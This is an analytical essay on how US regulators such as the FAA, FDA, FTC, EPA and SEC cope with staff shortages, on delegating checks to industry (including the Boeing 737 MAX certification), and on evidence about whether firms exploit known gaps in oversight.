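NHTSA, which oversees increasingly automated cars, has since lost more than a quarter of its staff. Its workforce fell from 772 to 555 in the first five months of 2025, according to Reuters, as the Trump administration encouraged federal employees to leave.

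### Why legislators resisted funding the FTC

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, made a similar admission without an audit. In April 2019 its chairman, Joseph Simons, told House Democrats that it had about 40 full-time staff working on privacy and data security, and five full-time technologists. CircleID's *US Federal Trade Commission Says It Lacks Resources* (2019), which covered a hearing that May, reported that Britain's data protection regulator had about 500 staff and Ireland's had 140. The comparison is imperfect because those regulators enforce general privacy laws, which the United States lacks. The FTC asked Congress for such a law at the same hearing.

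The legislators had also asked what the FTC would do with various sums, and Simons wrote that another $50 million a year would let it hire about 160 more people. Congress never funded that increase. In November 2021 the House approved $500 million for a new privacy bureau at the FTC as part of President Biden's Build Back Better bill, but the Senate never passed the bill.

The FTC's budget grew from about $310 million in fiscal 2019 to $430 million in 2023, and merger filing fees covered part of the budget. But that money had to pay for all of the agency's work, including competition cases. In 2023 the FTC set up an Office of Technology, which gives its lawyers technical help with investigations.

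House Republicans soon proposed cutting the FTC's budget. *A Compromise to Fund the Federal Trade Commission's Office of Technology* (Frazier, 2024) describes their bill for fiscal 2025, which would have cut the budget by $37 million and left it $146 million below the agency's request. The FTC's chair, Lina Khan, responded that the agency had 1,349 staff, down from more than 1,700 in 1980, and that it returned $14 to the public for every dollar it spent. These arguments did not address her opponents' main complaint, which was that she was writing rules that only Congress could make and bringing cases she expected to lose in the hope of changing the law. Some also objected to her lending staff to help the European Union carry out its Digital Markets Act.

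Few of them disputed that the FTC needed technologists. Melissa Holyoak, a Republican commissioner, praised the staff's expertise and the agency's contest for ways to detect cloned voices. Frazier therefore suggested a bargain that would have secured expertise for the FTC but limited how the agency could use it. The Office of Technology would stay out of rulemaking and work almost exclusively on studies of markets and technologies, which Republican commissioners also valued.

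The House's cut did not become law, because Congress funded 2025 largely by extending the previous year's budgets. But in May 2025 Khan's successor, Andrew Ferguson, told House appropriators that he planned to shrink the FTC to about 1,100 staff, roughly its size when Simons complained of a shortage.

### One task with one price at the FCC

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, had a much narrower problem. Its maps of where Americans could get broadband were unreliable, partly because they treated a whole census block as served if one home in it had service. In March 2020 Congress passed the Broadband DATA Act, which required the FCC to collect more detailed data and check it. That month the chairman, Ajit Pai, told a House budget hearing that the FCC had no money to carry out its duties under the Act, so he could not say when better maps would be ready.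 The Benton Institute's *FCC Chairman Pai* records that another commissioner, Jessica Rosenworcel, thought the agency could improve its maps in three to six months and wanted it to do so before awarding $16 billion in rural broadband subsidies. Pai called her estimate "flatly incorrect" and said that analysing the underlying data alone would take six months.

The FCC estimated that the new system would cost about $65 million in its first year. In December 2020, nine months after Pai's statement, Congress provided $98 million, much of it in a pandemic relief package. The FCC published the first version of the new map in November 2022, long after it had held the subsidy auction using the old data.

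This fits the idea that legislators pay faster for a single task with a clear price, but the FCC had other advantages. Congress had just ordered the work, so refusing to pay would have left its own law unenforced. The pandemic had made home internet access urgent, and members of both parties had rural voters who stood to gain from better maps.

### Price, crisis, allies and trust

Cost estimates helped most when someone powerful was ready to use them. The FDA panel's figures mattered in 2008, when committee chairmen could compare them with the president's budget. By 2012 the FDA's actual budget was $1 billion a year below those figures, and Congress was under no pressure to make up the difference. The FTC also gave cost estimates, but they were for a given number of staff, and the legislators who wanted to fund them never had the votes. The FCC's request was easier to meet than the FDA's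 because it needed only one decision, rather than the same decision five years in a row.

Crises affected the timing, but they did not always produce money. The heparin crisis helped the FDA get more funding, and the ignition switch scandal led to a larger budget for NHTSA and criticism of its management. The FTC made its admission a year after the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion that July, but Congress did not pass the privacy law or create the privacy bureau.

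The difference may lie partly in what the regulated firms stood to gain. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine until the FDA approves it, so an understaffed FDA can cost it money. Drug companies belong to the Alliance for a Stronger FDA, and former industry executives sat on the panel that estimated how much money the agency needed. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and technology companies need no approval from the FTC to launch a product. For both, a better-staffed regulator mostly means more investigations. Telecoms companies had mixed interests in the FCC's maps, since some wanted subsidies that accurate maps would help them win.

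Legislators distrusted the agencies in different ways. McCaskill doubted that NHTSA could use more money well, a concern an agency can answer by improving its procedures. House Republicans feared what the FTC would do if it were more capable, so a more detailed account of its shortages could not have reassured them. The House chairmen did not much trust the FDA's leaders either, and were investigating the agency's handling of the antibiotic Ketek while they campaigned for its budget. But they blamed the White House for the shortage of money, and the commissioner had publicly taken their side.

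## When the regulated industry fills the gap

Drug companies had been paying for part of the FDA's work through user fees for 15 years when the agency's advisers reported in 2007 that it was short of money. Aircraft manufacturers go further, and under an arrangement called delegation, their own employees carry out most of the checks that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires before it approves a new airliner.

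### A warning about aircraft certification in 1993

A manufacturer needs a type certificate, the FAA's approval of a design, before it can put a new airliner into service. Over about five years, the manufacturer gives the agency plans, analyses and test results to show that the design meets minimum safety standards. A 1958 law lets the FAA delegate parts of this review to approved employees of the manufacturers.

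After a 1979 accident killed 273 people, the Transportation Secretary set up a committee under the National Academy of Sciences to examine the FAA's delegation system. The committee concluded in 1980 that delegation was sound, but that FAA engineers were falling so far behind the manufacturers' engineers that the FAA's oversight was becoming superficial.

The gap remained thirteen years later, when GAO's *Aircraft Certification* (1993) reported that the FAA was delegating up to 95 percent of certification activities and that its staff no longer approved test plans or analyses of hypothetical system failures. The following month Mead, a GAO director, told Congress in testimony also titled *Aircraft Certification* (1993) that the number of delegates working on new airliners had risen from 299 to 1,287 between 1980 and 1992, while the number of FAA engineers and test pilots had risen from 89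 to 117. Each FAA specialist had about 11 delegates to oversee, up from three.

The FAA was weakest on the newest technology. Its engineers did not understand the flight management system of the Boeing 747-400, certified in 1989, so they let Boeing's delegates approve all of it. They also handed over key analyses of ten other systems, including the brakes, that the agency had kept for its own staff on earlier aircraft. A regulator can check the results of routine work it delegates, but here the FAA delegated work because it did not understand it, so it could not check the results.

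The FAA had known about the problem for years. An internal study in 1987 recommended a formal training programme, but officials said they could not afford one. Of the 12 engineers who approved aircraft software in Seattle and Los Angeles, only one attended a software course between fiscal 1990 and 1992. The agency had identified a need for 23 in-house experts in subjects such as advanced avionics, but it had eight. In 1989 another internal review warned that the agency was already delegating as much as it could properly manage, yet over the next few years it added about 90 delegates a year and about three staff.

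Yet the aircraft were generally safe. Investigators established the cause of 122 accidents between 1983 and 1992 that damaged an airliner beyond repair. The aircraft's design, systems or structure failed in 16 of them, while flight crews made errors in 84. Mead gave the manufacturers most of the credit and said it was unclear how much the FAA's staff contributed. One exception was a Boeing 767 that crashed in Thailand in 1991, killing 223 people, after a thrust reverser activated in flight. Investigators found that nobody had verified, through flight or wind tunnel tests, what would happen if a reverser activated at high speed.

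By 1996 the GAO had marked all three of its recommendations as implemented. The FAA had issued guidance on which functions its staff must perform themselves and how they should oversee delegates. It had also drawn up training profiles, decided that it needed 18 experts in all, and hired two more. None of this required it to delegate less. Most of the growth in delegation came before GAO's report, so the report cannot have caused it, and Mead accepted that FAA engineers could not reasonably review everything. But the disclosure mainly led to better rules for delegation, with little sign of the staff needed to apply them.

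### From individual delegates to company units

At that time the FAA appointed each delegate individually. The manufacturer paid the delegates' salaries, but they dealt directly with FAA engineers on their work for the agency. In 2005 the FAA created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which it authorises a company instead of individual engineers. Boeing set up its ODA unit in 2009 and chose the unit's members, who made findings on the FAA's behalf but answered to Boeing managers. The FAA approved the unit's manual, audited its work, and could keep any part of a review for its own staff. It still issued the type certificate.

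Overseeing one organisation instead of a thousand individuals suited an agency with few engineers, because it took fewer people. It also gave the FAA less direct contact with the people doing the checks. Members of the Boeing unit had to try to resolve technical difficulties inside the company first. They could contact the FAA directly only to better understand a documented method, and then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation.

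Congress wanted the FAA to delegate more. A law of 5 October 2018 required the agency to "delegate fully" the functions that a company's unit had authority to perform, though the U.S. Code no longer contains that wording. On 29 October a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, and another crashed in Ethiopia the following March. The two accidents killed 346 people.

### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

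In both accidents, flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down after a sensor gave a false reading. Boeing had first designed MCAS to improve the aircraft's handling in certain high-speed turns. During flight tests, the company extended the software to low speeds, which airliners fly at on every flight.

The FAA asked a team from NASA and ten aviation authorities, including the FAA itself, to examine how it had certified the system. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) presents the team's findings. The FAA at first delegated about 40 percent of the certification plans to Boeing's unit. It delegated more as the project went on, including safety documents on MCAS that it had initially kept. By 2016 Boeing's unit was responsible for 87 percent of the certification,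 according to Fierce Sensors' account of a later audit, *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

The FAA may have had too few people even for the certification work it kept. Its Boeing office had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, some of whom may have been new to the job. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme, who had to review certification documents and also audit Boeing's unit.

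The documents Boeing submitted would not have shown these engineers how MCAS worked. Boeing scattered its description across several of them. It did not update its system safety assessment after adding the low-speed function, because it considered high speed the critical case. The FAA received a summary of the possible hazards too late to influence the design, and Boeing kept the analysis behind it in internal files.

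The FAA largely left Boeing to decide whether MCAS counted as new. Boeing's engineers did not regard the system as novel, partly because a military tanker already used a version of it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought it was novel, given how much Boeing had changed it. In a February 2021 report, the Transportation Department's inspector general wrote that the FAA "relies on the manufacturer to identify which changes from previous aircraft models are significant" (quoted in Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight*). Boeing did not identify MCAS as significant, so the FAA did not focus on it.

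Members of the review team believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. That is plausible, but a larger staff might not have been enough. FAA test pilots knew by the summer of 2016 that MCAS would work at low speed, and Boeing mentioned the change to other FAA staff in briefings while playing down its importance. The information still did not reach everyone at the agency who needed it. The DOT Office of Inspector General found that the FAA and Boeing had both followed the established process.

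FAA engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the first crash. They began asking Boeing detailed questions in January 2019, nearly 20 months after the aircraft entered service. They then drafted a report concluding that an independent reviewer could not have worked out from Boeing's safety assessment how MCAS interacted with other systems. Managers were still reviewing the draft when the second aircraft crashed, and they never finished it.

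Both investigations also found signs that Boeing had pressured its unit's members. The inspector general cited documented cases in which managers pushed for a finding that the aircraft met the rules without allowing enough time for a review.

### The 2020 reform and its results

Congress changed course in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It repealed two parts of the 2018 law that had told the FAA to speed up certification, in part by making full use of delegation (Elias, 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*). The Act made it illegal to interfere with unit members' work for the FAA and required manufacturers to adopt formal systems for managing safety risks. According to a House committee summary in AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"*, the FAA must now approve unit members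 itself and appoint safety advisers to communicate with them. The Act also bars the agency from delegating certain findings until it has checked the assumptions about human behaviour behind them. Boeing, for example, had assumed that pilots would correct the aircraft's trim each time MCAS activated.

These changes deal with who chooses the delegates, whom they can talk to and what the FAA must examine first, but Boeing still pays the delegates. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the Act reported that Boeing had made retaliation harder by reorganising its unit, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions on pay and layoffs. The FAA told a House committee that Congress had since extended several of the Act's provisions and added annual training for unit members.

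Progress on the FAA's own procedures has been slower. The agency accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations in 2021 and set deadlines running to the end of 2025. The inspector general's page on the report lists two as open. One is to update the rule that lets a new version of an old aircraft meet some older safety standards, which is how Boeing certified the MAX.

In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not secured it properly. The failure was in production, not design, but it raised the same doubts about the FAA. That October the inspector general found the agency's efforts to resolve Boeing's production problems "not effective", as AIN (2024) reported. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2024) also found that FAA managers had begun a request to expand the Boeing unit's functions without knowing that colleagues were investigating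 claims of undue pressure there.

The FAA has since returned a different kind of authority to Boeing. Every finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA took over issuing these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, FAA and Boeing inspectors issued them in alternating weeks. In July 2026, the agency returned the work entirely to Boeing because the two groups were making similar findings (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

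Taking turns gave the FAA its own results to compare with Boeing's, something it lacked for MCAS. The comparison was limited because Boeing's inspectors knew the FAA was watching and because it covered only final checks on finished aircraft. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said government inspectors could now spend more time looking for defects earlier in production. That is a good argument for delegation if the agency has enough inspectors. In March 2026 the deputy inspector general told Congress that the FAA was short of inspectors and struggled to complete all its required inspections, according to Bloomberg Government's *FAA Inspector Shortage Threatens Air Safety, Watchdog Warns* (2026). In November the inspector general opened an audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers. The inspector general last audited the oversight of suppliers in 2008, according to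 Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026).

### Paying for drug reviews

The FDA dealt with its shortage of reviewers by charging drug companies fees, while continuing to review the drugs itself. By the early 1990s companies were waiting more than two years for a decision on a typical new drug, and people with AIDS were campaigning for faster access. Companies had resisted fees, partly because they feared that the Treasury would keep the money. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 met that objection by reserving the fees for reviewing drugs.

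The Act let the FDA charge companies a fee for each application and yearly fees on factories and approved products. The fee for a full application was $100,000 in fiscal 1993 and $4.3 million in fiscal 2025. A company owes it whether or not the FDA approves the drug. In return, the agency agreed that by 1997 it would decide on 90 percent of priority applications within six months and 90 percent of standard ones within twelve. The fees expire every five years unless Congress renews them, and the current programme runs until September 2027.

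GAO found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The FDA's staff for reviewing drugs and biological products grew from about 1,300 in 1992 to 2,300 in 2000.

Over the same period, the FDA's staff for all other work fell from about 7,700 to 6,600, partly as an unintended effect of a safeguard. To stop Congress from replacing public money with fees, the Act allowed the FDA to spend the fees only if it kept up its own spending on drug reviews, adjusted for inflation. The agency's direct funding did not keep pace with its costs, so it cut other work to keep up its spending on drug reviews.

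The fees also left too little money for monitoring drugs already on sale. At first, the FDA could not spend them on this monitoring at all. In 2002, Congress allowed it to do so for a limited time after a drug's approval, and in 2007 it removed the time limit. Between those two changes, Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx because the drug raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

### Do the fees bend decisions?

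A company owes the fee whether or not its drug is approved, so the fee cannot buy an approval. The more plausible worries are that the FDA needs the industry's support to renew the fees, and that reviewers working to a deadline will approve a drug they would otherwise have studied for longer. In a 2002 survey by the health department's inspector general, 18 percent of FDA reviewers said they had felt pressure to approve a drug despite their reservations. No similar survey exists from before the fees began in 1992, so it is hard to tell whether they made this pressure more common.

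GAO calculated that companies had withdrawn, for safety reasons, 3.1 percent of the new drugs approved in the eight years before the Act and 3.5 percent of those approved in the eight years after it. With so few withdrawals, such a small difference could easily be chance, and the result depends on which years are compared.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Evan James Zucker, Jerry Avorn and Daniel Carpenter, the historian of the FDA's reputation, found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff replied that the study contained errors and that the pattern was not significant after they corrected the data. Carpenter's team made corrections and still found a link, though a weaker one.

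Faster approval also helps patients. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that earlier access to drugs under the Act had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs that companies later withdrew at no more than 56,000 years. That figure leaves out drugs that stayed on the market with serious side effects, so the net benefit may be smaller than the difference between the two estimates.

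The source of the money may matter less than the conditions attached to it. An earlier study by Carpenter and colleagues, *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003), found that reviews became faster as the FDA gained staff, and that it made little difference whether Congress or the industry paid for them. If so, Congress could have bought much the same speed with public money and attached the same risky deadlines. Unlike public funding, the fees give the industry a role in setting the terms, because the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the companies before each renewal. Since 2007 the FDA has had to consult patient and consumer groups as well, and publish minutes of its talks with the industry. By the early 2020s fees paid for about two-thirds of its work on human drugs, so the agency could hardly afford to let them lapse.

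### When delegation still counts as oversight

The best argument for delegation is that the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft better than anyone else. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that most aviation authorities delegate, and it did not consider extensive delegation unsafe in itself if the regulator stayed involved. Only one passenger had died in a US airline accident in more than ten years.

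The other main argument for delegation is cost. In March 2019 the FAA's acting administrator, Daniel Elwell, told a Senate hearing that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. The FAA was defending its own system 17 days after the second crash, and few critics wanted to end delegation altogether. The review team asked only for enough experienced specialists in the Boeing office that the FAA would never have to delegate work for lack of them, which would cost much less. Even that may be difficult, since in 1993 the FAA had money for 11 in-house experts but could not fill three of the posts.

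Delegation creates a conflict of interest because the delegates' employer loses money when they delay an aircraft. User fees avoid this particular problem because public officials still make the decision. Delegation also weakens the regulator over time. When its engineers stop analysing new systems, they become less able to judge other people's analyses, which gives the agency more reason to delegate. The 747-400 and the 737 MAX fit this pattern, though high staff turnover and poor training also contributed.

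Delegation counts as oversight only if the regulator can decide for itself what is new or dangerous. The FAA could not do this for MCAS, and a government that relies on AI companies to test their own models faces a similar difficulty. Some aviation authorities publish criteria for what a manufacturer must bring to them, based on how critical or novel a feature is and on past experience. These criteria help only if the manufacturer describes the feature fully and the regulator employs someone who can recognise an incomplete description.

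The regulator also needs to repeat some of the checks, hear directly from the delegates and be able to take back work it has delegated. The FAA took back the final inspection of finished aircraft, but taking back the approval of a complex flight-control system would be much harder, because inspectors cannot replace software and human-factors specialists. The regulator must also be willing to delay an approval when it does not understand what it is approving, even if the manufacturer has customers waiting.

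Mead gave a small example of what independent expertise can add. While Boeing was developing the 777, one of the FAA's in-house experts heard from someone in the industry that the design left out crack stoppers, devices that keep cracks in the fuselage from growing to a dangerous size. The expert intervened, and Boeing began reviewing its testing procedures. The FAA engineer responsible had not asked for an expert's help because she believed there was no problem.

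## Whether firms exploit a gap once it is public

In March 2026, the deputy inspector general told Congress that the FAA was short of inspectors, in testimony that aircraft manufacturers could also read. An oversight body can therefore argue that admitting a gap invites firms to break the rules. How true this is depends on what the firms already believed and how much detail the admission gives them.

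### The deterrence model

Economists usually approach the question with a model that Gary Becker applied to crime in 1968. A firm breaks a rule if it gains more than it expects to lose:

gain > perceived detection probability × penalty

A firm's perceived detection probability is how likely it thinks it is to be caught. Suppose a factory could save $1 million by not treating its waste, and the penalty is $20 million. If its managers think they have a 10 percent chance of being caught, the expected penalty is $2 million and they comply. Then the regulator admits it has lost most of its inspectors. If the managers lower their estimate to 3 percent, the expected penalty falls to $600,000 and they stop treating the waste.

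The break-even chance of being caught is 5 percent, the gain divided by the penalty. An admission changes the firm's decision only if it moves the managers' estimate across that point, so a drop from 10 percent to 6 makes no difference, and neither does a drop from 4 to 2. If the managers already put the chance at 3 percent, perhaps because they had not seen an inspector for years, only the public learns anything from the admission. It could even deter a firm that had thought the regulator weaker than it is.

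Compliance is rarely all or nothing. *Firm Behavior under Unanticipated Change in Regulation* (Zhang, Li and Khanna, 2020) uses a version of the model in which a firm chooses how much to spend on controlling pollution. More spending makes a violation less likely, but each extra dollar reduces that risk by less than the one before. The firm stops when another dollar would save it less than a dollar in expected penalties. When inspections become less likely, it reaches that point at a lower level of spending and pollutes more.

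### Pollution on unmonitored days

The US Environmental Protection Agency limits particulate matter, the tiny particles in polluted air. To save money, it lets many monitoring sites operate only one day in six, and it publishes the schedule before each year begins. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings to compare monitored and unmonitored days near 1,193 sites between 2001 and 2013. The air held 1.6 percent more particles on unmonitored days.

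The difference exceeded 7 percent when a county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and it disappeared when pollution was far below the limit. Zou found no such pattern around sites that operated every day, or around monitors for toxic pollutants with no legal limit. After a site closed, pollution rose on the days it would have operated, and the difference went away. It is hard to think of anything other than the schedule that would produce all of these results.

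State and local governments may also have played a part, since the EPA uses the readings to judge whole counties and these governments face penalties if a county fails. Across 346 cities and metropolitan areas, officials were 10 percent more likely to issue a warning asking residents to drive less or save energy on a monitored day. Zou also doubts that factories could have coordinated without help, since they had no ready access to the previous month's readings. Counties with many wood-products factories tended to have the largest differences between monitored and unmonitored days. Those factories run at about 60 percent of capacity, so they can shift production between days more easily than a coal plant that runs around the clock.

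The amount of monitoring was the same throughout each six-day cycle, so Zou's comparison shows the effect of knowing the date of a check. It does not show what the EPA lost by publishing the calendar, because there was no secret schedule to compare it with. More frequent checks seem to help even when everyone knows the dates. At sites that operated one day in three, the difference was below 0.3 percent and not statistically significant, although Zou found a response at such sites far from a daily monitor.

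### When the inspectors went home

The US government partly shut down from 22 December 2018 to 25 January 2019 because Congress had not passed a budget. The EPA ran for a week on leftover money, then sent home more than 13,000 of its 14,000 staff for 30 days. Zhang and colleagues compared the air within three kilometres of about 200 coal-fired power plants with the air there on the same dates in the previous five years. Satellite readings of particles were about 15 percent higher while the staff were away.

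The plants' emissions of sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides did not detectably rise. Smokestack sensors measure those gases continuously, even when the government is closed, but enforcing the limits on particles depends on inspections and hand-collected samples. The published version of the study, *Monitoring and Enforcement and Environmental Compliance* (2025), concludes that plants temporarily cut back on cleaning their exhaust. Particle pollution returned to its earlier level once inspectors were back at work, according to the researchers' summary in The Invading Sea (2025).

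The contrast between the pollutants makes the result more convincing, because cold weather or high electricity demand should have raised emissions of the gases as well. It also suggests that a staff shortage weakens deterrence mainly where the checks depend on staff.

The same shutdown closed most of the SEC, which polices insider trading. It sent home 94 percent of its employees. Daniel Bens and three colleagues looked at what executives and other insiders earned from trading their own companies' shares. Profits averaged 0.016 percent of a company's market value per trade, against 0.011 percent in normal periods, as Sanborn (2025), in *Government Shutdown Could Leave Markets Vulnerable to Insider Trading, UNH Expert Says*, reported. For a company worth $14.6 billion, the average in the sample, that is a difference of roughly $730,000. American insiders' profits also rose relative to those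 of insiders in other countries, including Canada, where regulators stayed open. The American insiders were more likely than usual to sell ahead of very bad news, according to Bens, in *Do Corporate Insiders Respond to Variation in SEC Scrutiny?*

Any insiders who thought they were safer trading during the shutdown were right, since the SEC later brought fewer cases over those trades than over earlier ones. The SEC also stopped sending companies letters about problems in their annual reports, and did not make up for the missed letters afterwards.

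The SEC lost its staff all at once, but the unusual profits began about a week later. *Economic Consequences of Political Polarization*, the journal version of the study, attributes the delay to insiders revising their beliefs about how long the shutdown would last and how disruptive it would be. If so, insiders' perceptions mattered separately from the actual loss of staff. But the first week also included New Year, and insiders may have needed time to arrange their trades.

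### The EPA's announcement in March 2020

On 26 March 2020, the EPA announced that it did "not expect to seek penalties" from firms that missed routine monitoring and reporting, if the agency agreed that Covid-19 was the cause. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19* explained that the policy did not broadly waive the limits on pollution. The EPA still expected firms to comply where reasonably practicable and to document what they had done to prevent violations.

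*Deregulation in a Time of Pandemic* (Persico and Johnson, 2020) compared counties by how many industrial sites they had on a federal register of toxic releases. After the announcement, fine-particle pollution in counties with at least six sites rose by 0.82 micrograms per cubic metre relative to counties with fewer. The published version, *The effects of increased pollution on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, puts the relative increase at 11.8 percent.

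This is the best-known attempt to measure what happened after a regulator publicly stepped back, but the EPA also cut back enforcement, as Grist, an environmental news site, reported. The policy suspended monitoring requirements for firms that said the pandemic had affected them, according to *More Permission to Pollute* by EDGI, a group of researchers who track environmental data. If firms skipped tests and reports, it would be harder to know who broke the rules. The announcement also did more than admit a gap, because promising leniency lowers the penalty a firm expects as well as its chance of being caught.

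The pandemic makes the size of the effect uncertain. Persico and Johnson controlled for stay-at-home orders and for how far people travelled. But the pollution equation in their 2020 draft does not control for changes over time that affected all counties alike, such as the arrival of spring, which could exaggerate the increase. However, Grist's chart of the same weeks in 2017 to 2019 shows no similar rise.

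Other research on the EPA's retreat is less clear about firms. A small comparison of California counties, *Association of temporary Environmental Protection Agency regulation suspension with industrial economic viability*, found a possible effect on pollution from the oil industry but too little evidence to conclude the same for manufacturing. *The Transaction Costs of the Administrative Presidency* linked weaker enforcement of the Clean Water Act to a rise of more than 50 percent in health violations by local water systems that draw on rivers and lakes. Upstream polluters may have contributed to those violations.

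### Shortages that firms could not read about

Firms can also benefit from a shortage that the regulator does not disclose. *Wearing out the Watchdog* (Bonsall, Holzman and Miller, 2024) measured how many investigations each SEC office had open at a time, using records that were confidential when the companies made their decisions. It looked at companies that had to correct their published accounts, which often attracts the SEC's attention.

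CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Impact of SEC Case Backlog on Investigations* (2021) reports that an office whose backlog was one standard deviation above average was 10.4 percent less likely to investigate such a company. Its investigations were also 19.4 percent less likely to end in enforcement action. Busy offices still opened cases about misreported revenue and heavy selling by top executives, which are stated SEC priorities. They were less likely to open the cases in which shareholders had lost the most, which take longer.

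Companies that escaped SEC investigation in busy periods later had somewhat worse accounts than companies investigated in quiet periods. The researchers call this evidence modest, but it suggests that a company can learn of a gap without any public admission, by correcting its accounts and seeing that no investigation follows.

Blackburne (2014), in *Regulatory Oversight and Reporting Incentives*, studied the SEC offices that each review companies' reports from particular industries. Companies were less likely to publish accounts they later had to correct when their industry's office was better funded. The SEC did not publish each office's budget, but managers could estimate it by seeing how quickly the staff answered questions and which jobs the SEC was advertising, and many companies hired lawyers who used to work there.

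Firms also seem to respond when oversight gets stronger. In 2007 the SEC gave six of its smaller offices more autonomy, staff and money, and nearby companies manipulated their earnings less. But they also spent less on research and development, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *When the SEC Watches More Closely, Do Companies Take Fewer Risks?*

### Separating the admission from the shortage

None of the American studies isolates the effect of an admission, because none compares firms that heard it with similar firms that did not, under the same level of actual checking.

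| Study | What happened to actual checking | What firms could know |
|---|---|---|
| Zou | Followed a fixed schedule | The exact dates, in advance |
| Zhang and colleagues | Fell sharply | That the EPA had closed |
| Bens | Fell sharply | That the SEC had closed |
| Persico and Johnson | Fell | That the EPA had relaxed enforcement |
| Bonsall and colleagues | Fell as backlogs grew | Only what they could infer |
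| Blackburne | Varied with office budgets | Only what they could infer |

An experiment in Uruguay comes closer. The tax authority sent letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms, and researchers randomly varied the information in them about the chance of an audit and the size of the penalties. Firms had tended to overestimate the chance of an audit, so accurate figures lowered their estimates on average. *Tax audits as scarecrows* (Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues, 2023) reports that the firms then paid more tax, although the deterrence model predicts they would pay less. Whether a firm received a higher or a lower figure made little difference. The researchers suggest that any mention of audits frightened firms, regardless of the figures.

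This is some reason to doubt that honest figures encourage cheating. But a letter from the tax authority reminds a firm that somebody is watching, and a news story about a regulator with too few inspectors probably would not. The Uruguayan result also concerns taxes that small firms pay routinely, and a large company deciding whether to skip an expensive safety test is likely to calculate more carefully.

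### The case for secrecy

The best argument for keeping quiet is that firms may overestimate the regulator. If a factory's managers believe they face a 10 percent chance of detection when the true figure is 3 percent, the regulator gets compliance it could not enforce, and admitting its limits could end that compliance. The argument is strongest for firms that rarely deal with the regulator and so have little chance to correct their mistake.

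Large firms that deal with a regulator all the time are harder to fool about its capacity. In 2004, Toyota learned from an NHTSA investigator's e-mail that he knew little about the company's electronic throttle. Companies can also follow a regulator's decline in the news. The SEC's formal orders in accounting and auditing cases were on course to fall by more than two-thirds in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC's Earnings Fraud, Auditor Liability Cases Plunge Under Trump* (2025). The following March, Senator Jack Reed wrote to the SEC that its staff had shrunk by 17 percent, as Mother Jones' *Trump's SEC Is Going After Fewer Wall Street Crimes* (2026) reported. An admission from the SEC would have told securities lawyers little they didn't already know.

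Secrecy also hides a gap from people who might help fill it. In 2004 the SEC decided to publish its letters to companies about problems in their reports. Hutton, Shu and Zheng (2020) found that shareholders' lawyers then became better at choosing cases with merit and won larger settlements. The comparison is indirect, because those letters revealed weaknesses in the companies' reports, not in the SEC. But Bonsall and colleagues found that the SEC's confidential backlogs indirectly led to fewer shareholder lawsuits, because plaintiffs tended to follow its enforcement actions. Private lawsuits therefore did not make up for the SEC's lack of capacity, which plaintiffs could not see.

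Exposure can also push a regulator to work harder. In April 2010 the SEC's inspector general revealed that 33 employees and contractors had regularly viewed pornography on office computers. James Blann and Roger White compared the six regional offices involved with the five that were not. According to *How Does the SEC Respond to Reputation Shocks?* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the implicated offices opened about 145 percent more investigations of public companies in the quarter when the scandal broke, and did so again a year later when the SEC named them. Both increases lasted about one quarter. The scandal was about staff behaviour, however, and an office already working at full capacity may be unable to respond in the same way.

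On this evidence, keeping a general shortage secret has a real drawback and a doubtful benefit. Secrecy makes more sense for details that a firm could exploit.

### General shortages and exploitable details

A regulator that announces it can inspect only a tenth of the factories it oversees each year discloses a general shortage. If it also reveals which factories it will skip, when it will visit, or which tests it cannot run, it gives firms details they can exploit. The difference matters because random inspections can still deter violations even when everyone knows how few inspectors there are.

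Suppose the regulator from the earlier example oversees 100 factories and can inspect ten a year. If it draws the ten at random and keeps the list secret, each factory faces a 10 percent chance of inspection and an expected penalty of $2 million for a violation. Every factory complies, even though they all know the regulator's total capacity. If the list leaks, the ten factories on it comply and the other 90 can save $1 million each without risk. This assumes that an inspector always finds a violation. If inspectors find only half of violations, the chance of detection falls to 5 percent and the expected penalty falls to $1 million, the same amount a factory saves by not complying.

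Random inspections do not deter violations if the regulator can carry out too few of them. If it can inspect only three factories, each faces an expected penalty of $0.6 million and none complies. The regulator would need a penalty of more than $33 million to deter them all. Alternatively, it could announce that all three inspections will be among the 50 factories that do the most harm. Each of those would then face a 6 percent chance of inspection and an expected penalty of $1.2 million, so they would comply. The other 50 would know that they would not be inspected, but they would have broken the rules anyway. A regulator that cannot inspect every factory can therefore benefit from revealing which group it will inspect, provided it does not reveal the exact sites and dates.

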